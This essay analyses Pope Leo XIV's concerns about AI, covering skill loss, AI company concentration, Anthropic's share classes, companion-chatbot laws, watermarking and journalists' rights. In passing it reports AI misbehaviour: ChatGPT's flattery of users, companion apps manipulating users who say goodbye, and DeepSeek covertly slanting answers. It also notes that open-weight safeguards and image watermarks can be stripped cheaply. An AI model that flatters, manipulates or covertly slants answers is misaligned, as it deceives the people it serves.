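Leo warns about what happens "in the long run", but most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and nobody has randomly assigned people to years with or without AI. The nearest substitute is to compare behavior before and after ChatGPT appeared. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring platform over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Other things changed for students in those years, including the end of pandemic schooling, but it is harder to see why those changes would mainly affect the problems ChatGPT could solve.

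Most of this research concerns skills that people never acquired. Leo also fears that people will lose skills they already have, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that Polish doctors who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 percent before the AI was introduced. The study had no randomized comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. There is little comparable evidence on the "emotional and communication skills" he mentions.

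Few adults can do long division quickly, and nobody seems much the worse for it. But Liu and colleagues argue that some skills still matter even if AI is always at hand, because children need fractions to learn algebra, even with a calculator. Shen and Tamkin add that somebody has to check the AI's code, and that the AI group in their study was weakest at this. That second reason will matter less as AI gets better at finding its own mistakes.

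Leo writes that surrendering the imagination to machines "would mean burying the talents we have been given", an allusion to a parable in Matthew's Gospel in which a servant hides his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to use. On this view, people ought to think because thinking is part of growing up before God and other people. That reason applies however good the software is, and perfectly reliable software would only make it more tempting to stop thinking. Readers who don't share his faith may still partly agree, for example if they prefer to finish a crossword without looking up the answers.

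### Creative work "Powered by AI"

Leo also fears that much of the creative industry will be "dismantled" and replaced by products with the label "Powered by AI". Some freelancers have lost work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT came out, freelancers in exposed fields such as writing and editing got 2 percent fewer jobs on a large online marketplace and earned about 5 percent less a month. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that advertisements for writing and other work that ChatGPT could do fell 21 percent relative to manual work, and those for image-making fell 17 percent after image generators arrived.

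Both studies cover the period soon after these tools appeared. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the losses may well have grown. But the studies measure short online commissions, which are the easiest kind of creative work to replace. They provide little evidence about novelists, orchestras or film crews, and they don't show that an industry is being dismantled.

The music streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day, roughly a third of all uploads. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening, and Deezer judged most of that listening to be fraud, in which software plays the tracks to collect royalties. Poor quality may not be the reason people rarely listen to them, because 97 percent of people in a survey for the company couldn't tell AI music from human music.

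His phrase "unthought thoughts" suggests a loss of originality, and there is some evidence for this. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had taken ideas from an AI, but those stories also resembled one another more. *PAUSE* cites a study in which novice designers using the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than people who used an ordinary image search or no aid. But Contractor and Reyes found that essays written with AI were no more alike than those written without it.

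Leo's last complaint is that the masterpieces of music, art and literature are becoming "mere training grounds for machines". Training a model on Dante leaves his work intact for readers. The complaint is stronger for living writers, whose books help build a product that may compete with them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over about half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the settlement was for the piracy, not the training.

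## The claim that a handful of companies control AI

Leo XIV writes that only a handful of companies are behind the "enormous invisible force" that affects everyone. He worries about their "oligopolistic control" of systems that can steer people, often unnoticed, and can even rewrite the past, the Church's own past included. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has to react to what the others do. Some oligopolists avoid competing and keep prices high, while others constantly undercut one another, so we can't tell from the word alone how much power they have.

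A year earlier, Pope Francis (2025) had complained in *Condividete con mitezza la speranza che sta nei vostri cuori* that a few centers of power control an unprecedented mass of data and information. Leo also worries about what the systems do with it. In both the Italian and the English, he describes the systems themselves as able to steer people and rewrite history, so a company could change what people believe about the past without meaning to.

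### The people on Time's cover

Leo identifies the companies through their founders, whom he describes as "the creators of the 'Person of the Year 2025'". *Time* magazine gave that title to the "Architects of AI" themselves, whereas Leo's wording suggests that it honored AI and that these people had created it. The magazine deliberately chose people over the technology, as Catalini (2025) notes in *'Architects of AI' named Time magazine's 2025 person of the year*, although it had chosen the personal computer in 1982.

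One of the covers shows eight people. Seven founded or co-founded a company that works on AI: Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Fei-Fei Li (World Labs). The eighth, Lisa Su, runs the chip designer AMD, which others founded in 1969.

The cover is also a poor guide to who controls AI. Li's company, World Labs, is a startup, and CBS News identifies her by her post at Stanford University rather than by the company. DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014. The cover shows nobody from Microsoft or Amazon, though both are among the largest owners of AI data centers.

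Axios' *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025) reports that *Time*'s editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, also saw power as concentrated. He wrote that "a handful of business leaders" held more of it than anyone had seen since the Gilded Age of Rockefeller and Carnegie. Leo may have borrowed the word "handful" from Jacobs. He had some reason to read the issue, because gamblers had given him an 11 percent chance of being named Person of the Year.

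### Chips, data centers, models and users

Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the American antitrust authorities' 2023 guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds about 25 percent of the AI computing power chipmakers have sold since 2022. If the other four shared the remaining 46 percent equally, the five would contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150, to the score. The true score is higher, because the shares are unequal and smaller owners add a little, but it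 is probably still below 1,800.

Chip supply is much more concentrated. The big owners other than Google rely mainly on Nvidia, whose chips provide about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. That share alone adds 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Nvidia does have powerful customers, since four or five of them bring in about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI. Google is also a growing rival. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Nvidia and Google both depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips.

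The best models come from very few companies, though none stays ahead for long. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on an index that combines many tests, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

A newcomer would need an enormous amount of money to join them. Epoch AI notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from the big cloud companies. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

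Companies' shares of chatbot users are harder to work out because the reported user counts overlap and cover different periods. In 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, Google 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta a billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it had built into WhatsApp and Instagram. These counts are about a year old, but they suggest that most people who use a chatbot use one from a very large company.

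Leo's "handful" is therefore fair for data centers and the strongest models, while even fewer companies control chips. But the companies don't behave like a cartel, which would be unlikely to cut prices as much as they have. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell by more than 99 percent between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to 7 cents per million word pieces.

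### Chinese models that anyone can download

Some developers release *open-weight* models, which means they publish the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't switch off those copies or read what people type into them.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have been adopting them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees' Republican chairmen concluded that businesses choose these models because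 they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American ones.

This weakens Leo's claim, because a company that dislikes its American supplier can now leave. But the chairmen fear a new dependence. They write that Chinese developers are running up heavy losses with state support, that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. They compare this to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison is imperfect, since a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded even if the next version is expensive or unavailable. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they are making the case against those models.

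They write that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' priorities and assumptions, an argument close to Leo's own. They add that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, users have less real choice than they might expect from the number of developers, because a model trained on another model's answers tends to reproduce its patterns and mistakes.

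### Who votes at Anthropic

Control inside a company can be narrower still. Anthropic published its plan to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains who can vote. These are four of the five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
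| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (a single share) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the F share, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders on most questions. If they can't reach a majority, the F share follows the split among the public's votes. The F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, the founders could give away 98 percent of their stock without losing control.

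Investors still bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion, by the time Anthropic closed the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

The trust should be a check on the founders, because it chooses most of the directors and its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Anthropic is also less unusual than it looks, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. At Meta, Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes, so he has the final say over the Facebook and Instagram feeds.

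Leo might not object to all of this. He asks the heads of platforms to care for the common good as they care for their own children. Founders whom shareholders can't remove are freer to follow this request, or to ignore it, than hired managers who have to explain a bad quarter.

### Whether more competitors would help

More competitors would limit the damage from any one company's mistake. When OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, about 500 million people were using it each week. If 50 equal companies had shared those users, a mistake by one of them would have reached 10 million. More competitors would also limit any one company's political influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm made some users' opinions more conservative, and that effect matters more when a feed has a large share of the audience.

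Competition would do less to curb affectionate chatbots and the fight for attention, and could make both worse. Many companies already make companion apps, yet De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to users' goodbyes on five of the six apps they tested. When TikTok began to win over young viewers, Instagram and YouTube responded with their own endless feeds of short videos. If people at first prefer a warmer chatbot, as they did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a company that makes its chatbot less warm risks losing them to a rival, while a monopolist would not face that risk but would have little reason to make the change.

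Falling prices don't solve this problem either. Makers of free chatbots can't compete on price, so they have to compete on something else, and the time users spend is an obvious candidate.

Open-weight models make restraint harder to enforce. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. If the large companies all made their chatbots less affectionate, a small company could still download a model and train it to be as clingy as its customers wanted. But competition also lets people choose something better, such as Flourish, the only app in the goodbye study that didn't pressure users to stay.

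### Whether AI can rewrite history

Musk, one of the people on *Time*'s cover, has announced a plan that sounds very like what Leo fears. In June 2025 he wrote that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. A month earlier, Grok's output had cast doubt on whether the Nazis murdered six million Jews. In October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok.

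Governments can slant a model too. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* reports that the committee found that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, covertly changes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank whose head is also an Anthropic trustee, warns that Chinese models can carry the party's ideology abroad without further action from Beijing. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 is easy to notice, but readers who don't already know about the killings won't notice when a summary of modern Chinese history leaves them out.

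Models can also share errors, a subtler problem that makes asking a second chatbot a weaker check than it seems. Suppose three chatbots each get the date of a battle wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand, but if they all learned the wrong date from the same website, it will be one time in ten. Kim and colleagues tested a large number of models for shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, much more often than expected by chance.

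None of this shows that people's beliefs about the past have changed. The most direct evidence comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, in which Shu, Karell and colleagues had people read accounts of two twentieth-century American strikes. People who read summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being asked for a slant came away with more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia. This supports Leo's idea that a system can influence people without anyone noticing. But the experiment measured opinions after a single reading, so it does not show that history is being rewritten. To show that, researchers would have to follow people's beliefs about the past for years and separate the effect of chatbots from that of schools, films and politics.

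People have always learned history from a few dominant sources, including school textbooks and, more recently, Wikipedia. But anyone can open a Wikipedia article's history, see who changed a sentence and argue about it in public. A chatbot's answer is private and may differ from the one the next person gets, and a new version can describe the Crusades differently with no public record of the change. Historians would soon notice a badly wrong account of the Crusades, but they are less likely to catch a mistake about a minor bishop.

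Better source material would help. In 2024 *Time* agreed to let OpenAI use more than a century of its archives to train models and answer questions, according to Axios. That should make ChatGPT more accurate about the twentieth century, but also slightly more likely to reflect an American newsmagazine's view of it.

Much of the best material on Church history is new or hard to reach. The Vatican didn't open its archives on Pius XII, the pope during the Second World War, until 2020, and historians are still working through millions of pages. Chatbots have probably learned about him mainly from the decades of argument before that. The hundreds of fake sermons attributed to Leo are much easier to find online. A student who asks a chatbot in 2040 what Leo thought of Burkina Faso's military ruler could get an answer based on the deepfake, unless developers have filtered it out or the chatbot checks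 the Vatican's website.

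## Responsibility: rules for companies, chatbots and AI-made content

Leo XIV wants the people who run the handful of companies he worries about to act responsibly, and lawmakers to set rules. He doesn't ask governments to break up the companies. Responsibility is the first of his three pillars, and he divides it among four groups.

| Who | What Leo asks of them |
|---|---|
| Heads of online platforms | Look beyond profit to the common good, as they look after their own children |
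| Developers of AI models | Be open about design principles and moderation, so that users can give informed consent |
| National lawmakers and international regulators | Protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots and curb false or manipulative content |
| Media companies | Put professional values above the fight for attention, mark AI-made content, and protect the work of journalists and other creators |

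Leo wants to guide innovation rather than stop it, but he does not specify how. He mentions no bans, age limits, fines or new agencies. That is reasonable in a letter to the whole world, though people who share his aims could still disagree about nearly everything a parliament would have to decide.

Leo's boldest request concerns emotional attachment to chatbots. Read literally, it covers adults as well as children, and harmless fondness as well as dependence. Most chatbot laws are much less ambitious.

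### What governments have done about companion chatbots

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | AI notice where users could be misled; suicide protocol; break reminders for minors | No cap; users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Minors using companion chatbots | Limits on simulated romance, flattery and encouraging reliance; time limits; risk assessments | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 |
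| New York's 2025 law | AI companions | AI notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | $15,000 a day | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| New York's 2026 law | Minors using AI companions | Twelve banned kinds of feature; age checks | $25,000 per violation | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | Services offering continuing emotional interaction | No inducing dependence; no virtual partners for minors; reminders | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or suspension | In force since 15 July 2026 |
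| Italy's case against Replika | One company | Lawful use of data; clear privacy notice; age checks | €5 million fine | Fined in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems in general | No manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In force since February 2025 |
| GUARD Act (US) | AI companions | None for minors; age checks for everyone; AI notice every 30 minutes | $100,000 | Bill introduced in October 2025 |
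| Federal Trade Commission inquiry (US) | Seven companies | Answer questions about design, revenue and safety testing | None for the products themselves | Opened in September 2025 |

Most of these measures don't regulate users' emotional attachment to chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT, because the exceptions are for bots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service. But the bill only regulates what companies tell users and what they do in a crisis, and doesn't limit how affectionate their chatbots can otherwise be.

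New York's first law is similar. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Californians, by contrast, can sue for themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025).

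The two European measures are also narrower than they look. Italy's data protection authority stopped Replika from processing Italians' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Two years later it fined the maker, Luka, for lacking a valid legal basis for using the data, a proper privacy notice and an effective age check. A company could correct all three without changing how affectionately its chatbot talks to users.

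Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans deceptive and manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty. A regulator has to show that the technique materially distorted someone's behavior and caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to. A chatbot that begged a lonely pensioner for her savings would probably break this rule, but it would not do so merely by making her fond of it.

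### Laws against emotional dependence

Three of the laws regulate attachment. California's SB 1119, named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, followed in September 2026. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with stricter limits than SB 243, as the privacy group EPIC noted.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or claiming to understand the child because of their special relationship. The chatbot also may not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, discourage breaks, or ask for money to keep the relationship going. By default, push notifications and memory across conversations are off, and a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A company can avoid checking ages by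 giving most of these protections to all its users, so the law may affect adults too.

SB 1119 has some odd gaps. It deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the three-hourly reminder to take a break, without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, while most of the new duties start on 1 July, so children seem to lose the old protections six months before they get the new ones. Companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue don't need independent safety audits until 2032, which probably spares most makers of dedicated companion apps. Larger companies must publish a summary of each audit, but any full report they give the attorney general stays confidential, so the bill provides only part of the openness Leo wants from developers.

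Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text is weaker because it lets a company instead connect the child directly to a crisis line when the danger is imminent.

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars a chatbot from suggesting to anyone under 18 that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The chatbot also may not use flattery or encourage secrecy. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists building emotional dependency among the banned features. Companies must offer more than one way of checking age, including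 at least one that doesn't require a government identity document, and delete the data afterward, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

For adults, only China's law comes close to what Leo requests. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependency, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace social contact. They must end a conversation promptly when the user asks, which would rule out the manipulative goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues found. They must also warn users before closing a service. That would spare people some of the shock GPT-4o's users felt in August 2025, although the duty applies only when the whole service ends.

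The Chinese rules exclude assistants for work, study and general questions, so they might not cover someone who confides in a homework helper. The fines are trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also suspend a service, which is a more serious penalty. Leo could hardly recommend the rules as a whole, because the article that forbids inducing dependency also forbids illegal religious activities and content that offends "socialist core values", and a chatbot that prayed with its users could break that article. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security among the rules' aims.

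In the United States, Congress has left most of the rule-making to the states. Twelve had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026, LaCasse reports. The House of Representatives approved a package on children's online safety in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. A separate Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, aims to prevent "unhealthy emotional dependence", its sponsor said in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

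### Objections to regulating attachment

Democracies let adults gamble and drink, and both do more proven harm than affectionate chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable effect on the average user's emotional health, so a ban on adults using such chatbots would be hard to justify, however attached they become. A ban on particular techniques is easier to defend. Someone who says goodbye has already decided to leave, so a rule against chatbots making her feel guilty for leaving protects her freedom.

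American courts may also strike down some of the new laws as limits on free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could show only correlations between the games and aggression, and the evidence on teenagers and chatbots is no better. New York's rule against outputs that suggest a chatbot has opinions looks especially vulnerable because it singles out speech by its content. Limits on sexual material for minors are safer, since in June 2025 the same court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Courts also usually accept plain factual notices on commercial products, which helps explain why so many legislatures start with them. The judge in the Setzer case left open how much protection a chatbot's words have, and the question is still unsettled.

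*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Judiciary Committee, acknowledges that companion chatbots can offer users "support and comfort". The bill tries to allow for this by barring chatbots from urging children to depend on them while still letting them be kind and expressly permitting information about abuse and bullying. But if a boy tells a chatbot about bullying on Monday and its memory is off, it will have no record of that on Tuesday, which an adult would find rather heartless in a school counselor.

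Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of bans and age checks. She also worries that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gets some of its money from technology companies, but the criticism of age checks doesn't depend on who funds her employer. Age checks make adults prove their age to use a product that is legal for them. Parental controls, however, do least for children who confide in a chatbot without their parents' knowledge.

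Attachment is also very hard to define. It is a state of the user, so a law has to regulate something else, usually what the chatbot says, and such rules can be very broad. The first draft of New York's bill, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counted a chatbot's use of "I", "my" and "me" as an unsafe feature, so a chatbot could not have written "I don't know" to a 15-year-old. It also barred a chatbot from using personal information it had learned more than 12 hours earlier, such as the death of her grandmother.

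Lawmakers seem to have dropped the ban on pronouns before the bill passed, judging by the law firm Fox Rothschild's list of banned features. The draft had barred flattery only where a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, but the later bill barred it outright. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California bans only praise that is excessive for the context, which is a more sensible standard, but companies and courts will argue over what counts as excessive.

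A rule against excess might also miss the chatbots that are most effective at fostering attachment, since attachment in Kirk's trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth. California's time limits may turn out to be the most useful part of its law because they avoid this problem by not depending on what counts as affection.

Companies have a financial interest in these definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. OpenAI supported SB 1119. *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, asked Hochul to reject New York's bill. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* complained that an earlier version would cover educational and general-purpose tools. The complaint was reasonable, since any chatbot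 that holds a conversation can become somebody's confidant, but that is also the reason not to exempt general assistants.

### Whether it helps to remind people that a chatbot isn't human

Leo calls the imitation of human feeling deceptive, and a regular notice that says "this is an AI" seems like the obvious remedy. The rules differ on how often users should be reminded. New York requires an AI notice every three hours, and the GUARD Act would require one every 30 minutes. China requires a reminder of the time after two hours of continuous use. Few conversations last three hours, so most people would rarely see the New York notice after the first one.

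Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that people felt more heard after reading an AI's reply to their troubles than after reading a human's, but felt less heard if they knew an AI had written it. Labelling a chatbot as AI may therefore make it less comforting, which would be good for someone at risk of becoming dependent on it but bad for someone who just needs comfort.

Knowing that they are talking to software can also encourage people to confide. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people answered questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed that software controlled it were less afraid of revealing themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed that a person did. A notice that a chatbot is software could reassure a shy user that nobody will judge him.

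People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI, as the participants in Kirk's trial did. When Sewell Setzer used Character.AI, it already displayed a warning that everything its characters said was made up. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could even hurt those who are isolated, because they might hear at a bad moment that their only confidant can't care about them. This is plausible, but experiments have yet to show that it happens.

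A notice at the start of a conversation that the user is talking to a chatbot is easy to add and prevents outright deception. Repeating it to someone who already knows probably does little, and companies could test gentler alternatives, such as suggesting a break or asking whether the user has told a friend. A company worried about users becoming dependent would do more good by changing how the chatbot behaves.

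### How software marks AI-made content

An editor who follows Leo's request to mark AI-made content can easily label a picture that her own staff generated. To label one that a reader sent in, she needs marks from the AI software that show where it came from.

One kind is a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the content. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method for text in 2023. Before each new word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

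In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should be green. The probability of getting 140 or more by chance is less than one in 100 million. Short texts are much harder to judge. At the same proportion, a 20-word post would have 14 green words, and human writing would reach that number by chance about 6 percent of the time.

Editing also weakens a watermark. If someone replaces half of the 200 words, the green count falls to about 120 or lower. Human writing reaches 120 about once in 350 texts, so a university that used 120 as its threshold on 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 28 students. A higher threshold would clear those students but miss most of the edited AI text.

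Google's SynthID uses related methods for text and puts patterns into the pixels of images. Image watermarks can survive cropping and compression, but a determined user can often remove one by having a second image generator redraw the picture with almost no visible change. With open-weight text models, the software that picks each word also adds the watermark, and people who run the model on their own computers can simply leave out that step.

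The other kind of mark is *provenance data*, a signed record attached to a file. A camera or an AI tool records how it made the picture, calculates a digital fingerprint of the contents and signs both with a secret key. If anyone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the main standard, C2PA.

Although a signed record is very hard to forge, it is easily lost, because a screenshot contains only the picture and many websites delete such data when users upload a file. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with working provenance data to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to click on the description to find the notice.

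A genuine record can still mislead, because it may prove that a camera took a photograph without revealing that somebody staged the scene or that the caption names the wrong war. A missing mark proves nothing, and readers who get used to labels may trust unlabeled fakes more. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020. When some false headlines carried warnings, false headlines without them seemed more accurate.

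### Labeling laws in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read, and people who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Chatbots must also identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious.

The EU postponed several parts of the AI Act in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, but most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt. The European Commission has also published guidelines. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*, so the duty has applied in full for only a few days. Companies that violate the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation,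 notes that content published before the rules applied doesn't need new labels.

The EU rules require less of newspapers than Leo does. Newspapers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption is defensible, because readers mainly need someone to answer for mistakes, and an editor can do that even if AI wrote the draft. But Leo wants readers to know whether a human being is addressing them, and an unlabeled article doesn't tell them, even if an editor has reviewed it.

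Artists who make an obviously satirical or fictional deepfake also have some leeway. They must disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

China's labeling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, put more responsibility on platforms. AI companies must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no hidden label, the platform marks the content as possibly AI-made when the uploader says AI made it, and as suspected AI-made when the platform only detects signs of AI.

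This addresses the failure *The Washington Post* found, and the three levels are less misleading than a simple yes or no. But platforms still have to rely on detectors for unmarked files, and these miss many fakes. Users can also ask an AI company for content without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it themselves, and the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. In China, where users register under their real names, that record would help the authorities trace an anonymous satirist.

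### Protecting journalists' work

Leo says that the "authorship and sovereign ownership" of journalists' and other creators' work needs protection. Authorship means that readers know who did the reporting, while ownership gives the owner control over copies and a claim to payment. For most staff reporters, the newspaper is the owner.

Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts she discovered. If she spends three months proving that a mayor took bribes, a chatbot can give anyone her findings the next morning in different words, usually without infringing copyright. Newspapers have always repeated one another's scoops, but readers who wanted the details still had a reason to find the original. A good summary can remove that reason, and rules against copying sentences won't restore it.

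Publishers have a stronger claim against the use of their articles as training material, though courts haven't agreed on it. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the case was still open two years later. In February 2025 an American judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used another company's legal summaries to build a rival search tool. But the judge in the authors' case against Anthropic accepted training on lawfully acquired books as fair use. The difference may be whether the new product replaces the old one, and a chatbot that answers questions about the news is closer to replacing a newspaper than to replacing a novel.

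European law lets companies copy lawfully accessible material for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a form that software can read. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. Publishers are less free to refuse when the same company also runs the main search engine. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' articles for its AI answers without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search results.

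Some publishers have sold licenses instead. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Small papers have much less to bargain with, although a diocesan weekly or a local paper may be the only source for what happened in its town. The license fees go to the paper's owner. EU law gives journalists an appropriate share of what online services pay for press articles, but American law has no such rule, so American reporters depend on their contracts or unions for a share.

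None of these deals guarantees that readers will see the reporter's name. Courts can order payment for copying, but credit depends on how companies design their chatbots' answers. The broadcasters' test showed that those answers often get sources wrong. A chatbot that named the reporter beside the claim and linked to the article would do more for authorship, as Leo uses the word, than a license readers never hear about.

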